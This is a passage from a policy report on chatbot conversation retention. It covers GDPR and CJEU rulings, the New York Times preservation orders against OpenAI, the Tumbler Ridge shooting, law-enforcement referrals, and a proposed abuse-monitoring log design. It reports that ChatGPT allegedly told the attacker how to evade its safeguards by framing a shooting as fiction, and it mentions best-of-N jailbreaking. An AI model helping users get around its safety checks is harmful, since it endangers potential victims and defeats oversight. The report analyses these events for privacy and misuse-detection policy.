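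Breyer had a dynamic IP address, which changes with each new connection, and only his internet provider could match it to him. The CJEU held that such an address is still personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help. In Germany, an operator could apparently do this by going to the authorities after an attack.

But the court also rejected a strict reading of German law under which operators had to delete visitors' data after each visit unless they needed it for billing. The court said operators could have a legitimate interest in keeping their websites running, and the strict reading left no room to weigh that interest against visitors' privacy.

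Although the websites belonged to the state, the court treated their operators as private parties, so the ruling is relevant to companies. It interpreted the law that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR's legitimate-interests test is very similar. An AI developer could cite *Breyer* to support keeping connection records to defend against attacks. The case gives much less support for keeping prompts, because the court was asked about IP addresses and not the search terms in the same logs.

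### Digital Rights Ireland: limits on what governments can demand

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where. Companies had to keep the data for six months to two years so that the authorities could investigate serious crime. The EU's Court of Justice declared the whole directive invalid in 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

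*Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) explains that the Data Retention Directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to crime and those whose communications were protected by professional secrecy. The directive did not adequately limit the authorities' access to the data or vary the retention period according to how useful the data was. When the CJEU ruled it invalid, the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, welcomed the judgment as a limit on blanket government surveillance (*The CJEU rules that Data Retention Directive is invalid*, 2014).

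In 2016 the court applied the same reasoning to national laws. Later rulings allowed more retention when the data is less revealing or the threat is greater. The table combines Mildebrath and González Vidal's account with the one in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026).

| What a law may make companies keep | Acceptable reason |
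|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | A genuine threat to national security, for a limited time |
| Traffic and location data for selected people or places | Serious crime |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Serious crime, or any crime if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data |
| Customers' names and addresses | Any crime |

These rulings restrict governments and legislatures, whereas the GDPR governs developers that choose to store conversations. But if a government ordered AI developers to keep everyone's prompts for the police, the objections would be at least as strong, because prompts reveal more than the times of phone calls do.

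A pending case comes closer to abuse monitoring because it concerns a Belgian law on keeping communications metadata to combat fraud, malicious use of networks and security breaches. In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, proposed that the court reject several of the law's rules. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), one of his objections was that providers could sometimes decide which data to keep and extend the retention period. OpenAI's right to keep API logs longer when it considers this "reasonably necessary" is open to a similar criticism, though it comes from a company's terms rather than a law.

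Szpunar also suggested that laws could allow blanket retention of traffic and location data if companies kept the different types apart throughout, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, argue that this would undo protections the court has built up since 2014. They point out that the court has always treated storage as an interference with privacy, whether or not anyone looks at the data. Szpunar's opinion is not binding, and the court had not ruled by late November.

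A new EU data retention law could cover more service providers than the old one. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been preparing a possible proposal, although its prospects have become less certain. An expert group set up by the Commission wanted a law to cover any service provider that could supply electronic evidence, which might include AI developers. Several governments have considered including Signal and WhatsApp, according to heise online's *Data Retention*. If the law covered Signal, the company would have to keep more data than it does now.

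There is limited evidence that data retention laws help. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which law enforcement agencies couldn't give reliable figures for how many cases had depended on the data. A 2026 study of 11 countries found that crime fell, but not until at least a year after retention laws took effect, and apparently because people felt watched rather than because the police caught more offenders.

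Some campaigners and academics prefer a "quick freeze", in which the authorities order a company to preserve data it already holds. A company does much the same when it copies a flagged conversation into a separate store and lets the rest of the log expire. Both methods fail if the company deletes the relevant data before anyone becomes suspicious.

### SRB: when a pseudonym takes data outside the law

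The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people who wrote the comments, the data may not be personal data for that recipient.

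But the court also held that people's opinions are personal data about them, and that the Board had to tell the commenters about the transfer even if Deloitte could not identify them. This duty depended on whether the Board could identify the commenters when it collected their comments. The case concerned a law for EU institutions, but PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection* explains that the reasoning also applies to the GDPR because the two laws are so similar.

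Suppose an AI developer sends an outside auditor a list of entries such as "user 7f3a, cyber, high", but keeps the table that links each code to a real name. The list is still personal data for the developer. It might not be personal data for the auditor, but the developer must still tell its users that it shares such data.

If the auditor also receives the conversations, the text may identify the users who wrote it. Under the GDPR, whether data is anonymous depends partly on how much time and money identification would take with current technology. As AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested make identification faster and cheaper, fewer recipients will be able to claim that conversations without names are anonymous.

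The European Commission has proposed changing the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS asked lawmakers to reject the change because they feared it would narrow people's rights and make the law less certain, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Privacy Regulator Objects to Narrowing Individual Rights* (2026). Negotiations on the wider package were still going on in late September, when Berjon advised the negotiators in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*.

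### What the AI Act means by logs

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months, but these logs won't necessarily contain conversations. *Article 12*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people notice risks and monitor how the system works.

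High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. If an employer uses an AI model to rank job applicants, the log might record when the system ran, which version ran, each applicant's score and a reference to their CV. The log would not automatically have to include the CV itself, though investigating a discrimination complaint might require a copy.

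The article mentions input data only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Even these systems need to log only the input that led to a match, along with the times of use, the database searched and the people who checked the result.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute describes the same six-month minimum for organisations that use the systems. Neither duty would justify keeping every chatbot conversation for six months.

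These duties have not started yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

US law imposes one strict duty to preserve content, even under zero data retention (ZDR). Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. The provider must then preserve the contents of its report for a year. In 2024, Congress extended this period from 90 days.

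The provider must also preserve other files that are reasonably accessible and could give context about the material or the person. If someone uploads an illegal image to a chatbot, those files could include the surrounding conversation. A ZDR contract can't cancel this duty, which helps explain why OpenAI's ZDR terms make an exception for these images.

However, the law does not require a provider to search for such material. A developer that never examined uploads would have little to report, just as Signal can't report pictures it can't see. The duty is therefore a reason to preserve specific material for a year once a provider finds it, but not to store everyone's conversations in case one turns out to be illegal.

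For data about Europeans, a US legal duty doesn't count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, because the obligation must come from the law of the EU or a member state. The EDPB's draft guidelines offer another possible basis for complying with requests from foreign authorities. According to A&O Shearman, a company that would face penalties for refusing may have a legitimate interest in complying, but it must still weigh that interest against the person's rights.

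### Other American laws

COPPA, the federal children's privacy rule, covers services that are aimed at children under 13 or know they are collecting a child's data. These services may keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary and never indefinitely. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that breaks a published promise to delete conversations, because that would deceive consumers. A court can order a company to preserve chats, and the Stored Communications Act governs how the authorities obtain many stored records.

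California's general privacy law comes closest to the European principles. Larger businesses must say how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or how they will decide. They may not keep it longer than reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed. Californians can ask a business to delete their information, but the business may refuse if it reasonably needs the information to detect malicious or illegal activity. An abuse-monitoring log would often fall under this exception.

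California's and New York's AI safety laws require developers to report safety incidents, but not to store users' conversations in case one occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If they redact a safety document before publishing it, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A developer would still find it easier to explain an incident if it had kept the relevant conversations.

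Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports must not include personal information about users. An operator could comply by counting each referral as it happens and deleting the conversation.

The table shows the main duties as of December 2026.

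| Duty | Data covered | Period | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR storage limitation | Personal data, including most conversations | No longer than the purpose requires | Companies and most public bodies |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* and later rulings | Communications metadata | No blanket retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime | EU and national lawmakers |
| AI Act logging | Events in high-risk systems | At least 6 months, once the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and organisations that use the systems |
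| US child abuse reporting | The report and accessible related files | 1 year after the report | Online service providers that know of the material |
| COPPA | Personal data of children under 13 | As long as reasonably necessary, never indefinitely | Services aimed at children or aware of their age |
| California privacy law | Californians' personal information | No longer than reasonably necessary for the stated purpose | Larger businesses |
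| California SB 53 | Incident reports; unredacted safety information | Report normally within 15 days; keep the information for 5 years | Developers of the most powerful models |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports | Report within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most powerful models |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals | Report yearly from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots |
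| General US federal rule on chatbot conversations | None | None | Nobody |

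## Courts, police, leaks and sales: what has happened to stored conversations

US law sets no general retention period for chatbot conversations, but a judge can impose one on a single company. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and for more than four months OpenAI saved everything it would normally have erased.

### An order to stop deleting

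The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's replies as evidence, partly because some users might have asked it to get around a newspaper's paywall. According to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*, the court refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete.

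Four months later Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, went further and ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI (2025) asked her the next day to reconsider, because the order made it disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

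A company must obey such an order even if it has promised its users a shorter retention period. OpenAI's deletion policy also makes an exception for legal duties. Deleted chats still disappeared from users' screens, but OpenAI moved the data to separate tables instead of erasing it, and only a small legal and security team could open those tables.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users probably delete chats because they are infringing copyright. That may be true of a few people, but the order also made OpenAI keep chats that people had deleted for better reasons, such as a private question about a medical test.

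The order did not reach everyone. The table follows OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

| Customer | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI stored their chats |
| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | Yes | OpenAI kept logs for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | Wang excluded it at a hearing on 27 May |
| ChatGPT Edu | No | OpenAI gives no separate reason |
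| API with ZDR | No | OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve |

OpenAI stored Enterprise customers' conversations, and these were exempt from the preservation order only because Judge Wang excluded them. Zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers didn't depend on her decision, because OpenAI didn't keep their prompts. Signal likewise can't hand over messages in response to a subpoena, because it doesn't keep them. A court might try to make a company start recording conversations, but that would be a much bigger demand than telling it not to delete them, and Wang did not make it.

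The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep the data it had already saved from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but it had to keep the rest. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts associated with about 90 web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

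Suppose a woman in Chicago deleted a ChatGPT conversation about her divorce on 20 May 2025. OpenAI would ordinarily have erased it by 19 June, but still had it in October. OpenAI would have been free to erase the conversation if she had written it in Paris.

### Handing over 20 million chats

The news organisations also wanted to read conversations, and first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million of these with identifying details removed, then tried to narrow this by searching the sample and handing over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work.

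Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She thought OpenAI had not shown a risk to users, given the de-identification and a protective order, which limits what the other side may do with evidence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein agreed on 5 January 2026, finding that her rulings were not "clearly erroneous" (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He also thought the chats deserved less protection than wiretapped phone calls, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily (National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026)).

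OpenAI complied. It masked personal details and set up access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that weren't directly relevant. The masking probably missed some details. If it missed identifying details in only one conversation in a thousand, 20,000 conversations in the sample would still contain them. The protective order may therefore matter more than the masking, because a lawyer looking for copied articles has little reason to work out who wrote about a divorce and could get into serious trouble for publishing the name.

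In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop its models reproducing copyrighted books and articles, and they were available only because OpenAI had kept them for its own reasons.

One developer's choices can also affect another's users. Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in a separate case, and OpenAI complains that both Wang and the Times relied on that agreement.

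### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content, but she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted police to the banned account.

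Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the chats in the case secret, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered their release on 8 December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

OpenAI had pointed to the investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the police hadn't asked for secrecy. OpenAI had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley replied that the request had been pending for more than a month and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest. The provincial government wanted the chats released.

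OpenAI's third argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when certain companies may disclose what their customers write. Corley held that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which is narrower than holding that it doesn't apply. The Act fits chatbots awkwardly because lawmakers had in mind companies that carry or store other people's messages, and a chatbot writes half of the conversation. If other courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, users will lose a federal limit on what developers may disclose about them.

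Corley withheld the chats about making explosives and other weapons. She would not redact possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who had said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the lawsuits.

Some of the chats had already leaked. The magazine Mother Jones published accounts of them in September and November, the second quoting several unnamed sources. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get past its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction. The Canadian Press does not say who supplied the material. Corley cited the media coverage as one reason sealing everything would be inappropriate, so the leak made it harder to keep the remaining chats private.

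British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating too. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's order for certain documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). The commissioner is reportedly seeking the chats and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report them (Lee's *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026)).

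OpenAI detected the first account eight months before the killings, which are often taken as an argument for more monitoring. In June 2025 it made the wrong decision about what to do next. Storing more text would not have changed that decision, although a better way to recognise a banned user might have stopped the second account.

### When OpenAI goes to the police

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, by 2025 OpenAI was using software to flag conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to hurt others, and a reviewer could contact the police if the threat was imminent.

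OpenAI described looser criteria in *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026. The company still reports only an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, but the user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. Reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. If they see signs of serious harm, OpenAI investigates further and may consult mental health experts in difficult cases.

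This procedure depends on stored text, because a reviewer can't judge behaviour over time from a single message. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for giving little detail about how the system works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how OpenAI would treat a novelist who describes a shooting over several weeks.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It says over a billion people use its models each week, so this is roughly one referral for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people or how many led to arrests.

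The most useful missing number is how many referrals turned out to be mistaken. Most people would probably accept the system if police found a real danger in 150 of the 200 cases. If they found one in only 10 of them, officers would have questioned about 190 other people over something they typed to a chatbot. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the number of mistaken referrals.

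In Florida, a ChatGPT user repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local police, who found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* reports that he pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. The case is good evidence that a stored conversation can protect someone who has never used the service and doesn't know the conversation exists.

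The second case is less clear. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer who, they said, had spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. They held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked replies that might show that ChatGPT had encouraged him, or that the conversation was fiction.

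OpenAI is also adding a response that doesn't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI would only need a count of ended chats to trigger the pause, so it wouldn't have to keep their text for this measure.

### What governments and lawyers ask for

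Authorities can also approach the developer first. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Government requests for data other than content | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 28 |
| Child-safety reports that OpenAI sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | 126,597 |

OpenAI sent about 160 times as many child-safety reports as it received government requests. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image. But it suggests that the authorities learn about far more activity from the company's own checks than from their requests to the company.

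The first three rows count requests, not disclosures. According to TechSpot, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of its users.

Most requests start with a known person, but if stored prompts are searchable, a request can also start with a prompt and seek the person who wrote it. In one American child-safety case, a suspect told an undercover officer about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, and the government asked OpenAI to identify who had written them. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, considers this request well targeted and useful but warns that governments could misuse the method. For example, a government could look for its critics by asking who had requested help with a banned leaflet. A developer could not answer such a request if it had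 deleted the prompts or kept them with no way to link them to accounts.

In Canada, police can make a company preserve data while they apply for a judge's order to obtain it. Lee explains that they don't need a judge's approval to demand preservation, only reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. This works like the "quick freeze" that some European campaigners prefer over blanket retention.

Private lawyers also seek stored conversations. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot. In one, a teenager was suing social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which he asked what his father had meant about a million-dollar settlement. His own lawyer said the messages didn't affect the outcome, but the teenager had probably not expected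 the companies he was suing to read them.

Such evidence is often easier to get from sources other than an abuse-monitoring log. Police with a warrant to search a phone, for example, may find the whole chat history in the app.

### A leak, a sale and outside readers

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that Anthropic later accused of copying Claude, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including readable user chats. The entries went back only about three weeks, so deleting logs after 30 days would not have protected these users, but requiring a password would have.

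A company can also lose control of its logs by going bankrupt. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, whom many users have treated as friends. In November 2026 the chat logs of 20 million users became part of a sale under Chapter 11, the US process for reorganising a bankrupt company. *AI Weekly*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quotes Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who called this possibly the biggest "nightmare scenario". EPIC's Calli Schroeder described bankruptcy as a way to escape privacy obligations for free.

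Schroeder's worry is reasonable but a little exaggerated, because US bankruptcy law puts some limits on selling personal data in breach of a company's privacy policy. Someone who told a character about an abusive parent trusted one particular company, and a buyer may want the chats for advertising or for training a model.

In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their allegation that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. This is only an allegation, and much may depend on what OpenAI had told its users. Google, for comparison, warns Gemini users that some reviewers work for other companies.

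### What shorter storage would have changed

To compare the cases, suppose that each company had deleted all text after 30 days, including users' saved chats, or had never stored any.

| Case | All text deleted after 30 days | No text stored |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that users deleted in 2025 | Little change, because the order stopped deletion | Nothing to preserve |
| The 20 million and 88 million logs | Far fewer old chats to hand over | Nothing to hand over |
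| Tumbler Ridge, before the attack | OpenAI could still have found and reported the first account | Software could have blocked requests, but reviewers would have had no earlier chats to read |
| Tumbler Ridge, after the attack | The first account's chats would have been gone | No record of what ChatGPT had replied |
| The Brazilian farmer | About half of the two months of chats | Perhaps a series of alerts |
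| DeepSeek's open database | No change | No chats exposed |
| Character.AI's sale | One month of chats to sell | No chats to sell |
| Outside reviewers, if the claim is true | Little change, because they could read a chat within days | Nothing to read after the reply |

Deleting text after 30 days would have protected the oldest conversations most, including the 88 million older logs and most of what Character.AI had available to sell. These conversations are also the least useful for stopping an attack that someone is planning now. However, users would have lost their own chat histories, and a person who has talked to the same character for two years might be more upset by that than by the risk of a sale.

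Keeping logs for a shorter period would have given little protection against a court order, an open database or a reviewer with access, because all three can expose a conversation while it is new. Separate controls on who can open a log would have given more protection against the open database and the reviewer.

A developer also has to choose a short retention period before it has a reason to hide something. The agreement that ended OpenAI's preservation duty left both sides bound by Rule 37(e), under which a federal court can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. A company can defend deleting logs after 30 days if it has always done so, but a judge is likely to question the practice if the company adopted it the week after a shooting.

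Tumbler Ridge is the best argument for keeping some text much longer than 30 days. If OpenAI had deleted the first account's chats a month after the ban, they would have been gone by the end of July 2025. Nobody could now check whether OpenAI's staff had good reason to think the account holder was not an imminent threat. The families suing OpenAI would have had to rely on the company's own description of chats that only it had read. OpenAI also could not have gone back to the account in April 2026 to check whether its new criteria would have led to a report.

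This argument for keeping chats applies to the few accounts that a developer bans for violence, but not to the woman in Chicago, whom nobody suspected of anything.

People whom a developer mistakenly reports may also need the text of their conversations. If OpenAI had kept only scores for the Brazilian farmer, the police might still have acted on several entries reading "violence, high", and his lawyer would have had no conversation to request.

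## What privacy and misuse detection require of each other in a retention policy

A consumer chatbot is the hardest kind of AI service to write a retention policy for, because its users can't negotiate a contract, keep the logs in their own cloud account or ask a security department to review alerts. The policy below is for an imaginary chatbot whose model is capable enough to help with serious crime. The retention periods are illustrative, and a real developer would have to test them.

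### A policy, field by field

The policy covers only the abuse-monitoring log. Users control their chat history separately, and reviewers may not browse it.

| Field | Form kept | Period | Who may read it | What changes the period | Older practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A code, with a separate table that links codes to accounts | 90 days | Software; two approved employees together can look up the account | A confirmed case | Pseudonyms in web logs |
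| Network address | Full, then a code made with a secret key | Full for 7 days, coded until day 90 | Security engineers for 7 days, then software | A confirmed case | Salted hashes in web logs |
| Time | To the second, then only the date | Exact for 7 days, date until day 90 | Security engineers for 7 days, then software | A confirmed case | Web logs, then Signal's connection date |
| Length | Number of tokens in the prompt and reply | 7 days | Security engineers | Nothing | The size field in web logs |
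| Classifier score | Category, level and classifier version, for suspicious exchanges only | 90 days | Software; reviewers after an alert | Deleted early if a reviewer finds it wrong | Web applications' records of failed security checks |
| Prompt | Full text, encrypted | 30 days | Software; reviewers after an alert | An alert copies it to a case file | Separate files for request bodies |
| Reply | Full text, encrypted | 30 days | Software; reviewers after an alert | An alert copies it to a case file | None |
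| Flagged case file | The relevant exchanges and scores | 30 days if a reviewer clears it, 2 years if a reviewer confirms it | Reviewers and appeals staff | An appeal or a court order | Messages that recipients report to a messenger |

The 30-day retention period for text starts when the user sends the prompt, even for saved chats, unlike at OpenAI and Anthropic. So when someone deletes a two-year-old chat, the monitoring log no longer has a copy, though a case file might.

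Exact times and addresses help engineers investigate a flood of requests, but a week is long enough for that. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, cites a warning that timestamps and details of someone's activity can help outsiders identify them, even when the record's identifier reveals nothing. The policy therefore reduces exact times to dates after seven days.

The account code stays the same because changing it every month would split a slow campaign across several codes. Entries expire after 90 days, so someone reading the log can normally see only 90 days of activity under one code. Someone who copied the log in spring and again in autumn could still join the two copies by matching the codes.

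One high score, or five medium scores within 90 days, starts a second, slower automated check. If this check can't rule out a violation, a reviewer sees the relevant exchanges under the code. Employees can look up the account only after the reviewer has confirmed a violation, except when someone's life seems to be in immediate danger.

### Conditions that protect privacy

For each field, the developer should name a threat that the field helps detect. Length helps detect best-of-N jailbreaking, which usually comes in bursts, so keeping it for seven days is enough. The coded network address helps link accounts that one person or group controls, which can take months. If nobody can name a threat for a field, the developer should stop recording that field.

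The developer needs evidence that keeping conversations longer catches more misuse. Reviewers could record the age of the oldest exchange they needed in each confirmed case. If they confirmed 200 cases in a year and only six required text more than 20 days old, cutting the retention period from 30 days to 20 would have weakened at most 3% of the cases and reduced the amount of text stored at any one time by a third.

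The developer can't use these notes to learn what a 60-day log would catch, because it has no text that old. But staff could stage frauds from test accounts over 20, 40 and 80 days and keep that text for as long as they like, since no real user wrote it. Volunteers' conversations could show how many false alarms each retention period produces. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends regular tests of misuse detection, including simulated attacks. IST (2025), a security think tank, asked NIST to also have developers assess how well detection works over time.

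Logged conversations should expire automatically, including in backups. An employee who wants to keep a conversation longer has to open a case file and give a reason.

The developer should not train its chatbot on the monitoring log. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five consumer chatbots. One provider extends storage from 30 days to five years if the user agrees to training. With at least two others, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a user's refusal of training for the whole conversation. Christakis recommends that the retention period not depend on whether the user agrees to training.

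Whether to train safety classifiers on logged conversations is a harder question, because real attacks are the best examples to learn from. This policy allows it for confirmed cases only. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sets a comparable limit on the threat information its members share. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) restricts members' use of that information to listed safety and security purposes, which include making artificial training data to fix known safety gaps.

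Whenever an employee opens a conversation, the system records who did so and why. An outside auditor receives a daily hash of this record, so nobody can change it unnoticed. Christakis proposes that providers notify users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to human review. This policy sends the notice after the reviewer has decided, because an earlier notice could warn a real attacker. The notice lists the exchanges the reviewer read and explains how to appeal to a different person.

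The developer should also publish the number of accounts it bans, appeals it processes and law enforcement requests it receives, as Anthropic already does, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Publishing how many people's conversations employees read, and how many of those people had done nothing wrong, would also help. If reviewers read the chats of 10,000 people in six months and cleared 9,500 of them, users would have good reason to demand a better classifier.

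### Conditions that make detection possible

Detecting misuse requires keeping some records across sessions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes stored logs as a cheap way to find patterns that live checks miss, but acknowledges that comprehensive logging raises significant privacy concerns. Because the Forum's members include companies that keep such logs, its acknowledgment of the privacy concerns is more informative than its support for logging.

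An alert is not much use if nobody can find the account behind it, so there has to be a table linking codes to accounts. Requiring two employees for each look-up makes it harder for one person to check on a neighbour or former partner.

In serious cases the developer must also be able to keep evidence for more than 30 days. Keeping it for two years gives a victim, a court or the banned user time to ask for it. The case file also holds coded versions of a banned user's phone number and payment card, which could help the developer recognise someone who opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

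Temporary chats must leave the same entries in the monitoring log as saved chats. If they didn't, people planning a crime would choose the temporary setting, and the developer would mostly store the conversations of people with no such plans. The setting would still keep a chat out of the user's history and out of training.

This rule limits how far the developer could adopt Christakis's main proposal, a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. The mode would have strict retention limits, minimal human review, encryption to keep insiders out, and a ban on training and advertising. But a poisoner could use a health mode to ask about lethal doses as easily as a patient could. The developer could still keep the text for the usual 30 days and let reviewers see a conversation only if it scored high. A careful poisoner whose questions all scored medium would then escape review, which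 may be acceptable if patients would otherwise be afraid to ask about their medication.

### A novelist flagged by mistake

A novelist is writing a thriller about a nurse who poisons patients, and she asks the chatbot for help with the medical details.

| Date | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | She asks which drugs a routine blood test would miss, and the classifier records "poisoning, medium" | Software |
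| 19 March | Her fifth medium score starts the second check, which can't rule out a real plan | Software |
| 20 March | A reviewer reads the five exchanges and the text around them, finds chapter numbers and a request to make the nurse more likeable, and clears her | One reviewer, who sees a code instead of her name |
| 21 March | The system tells her what the reviewer read and deletes the five scores | The novelist |
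| 19 April | The case file expires | Nobody |

The writer may well resent that a stranger has read part of her unfinished book. But she keeps her account, and the false scores don't count against her later.

A metadata-only policy would have been better for her. It would have shown someone sending long prompts in the evening, and nobody would have read them. A policy that kept scores without text would have been worse, because five entries for poisoning would have stayed on record and no reviewer could have seen the chapter numbers.

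She still has half the book to write, so she will probably trigger more alerts. The reviewer can add a note to her code that raises the number of medium scores needed for another poisoning alert. The note should not exempt her completely, because a real poisoner could also claim to be writing a novel.

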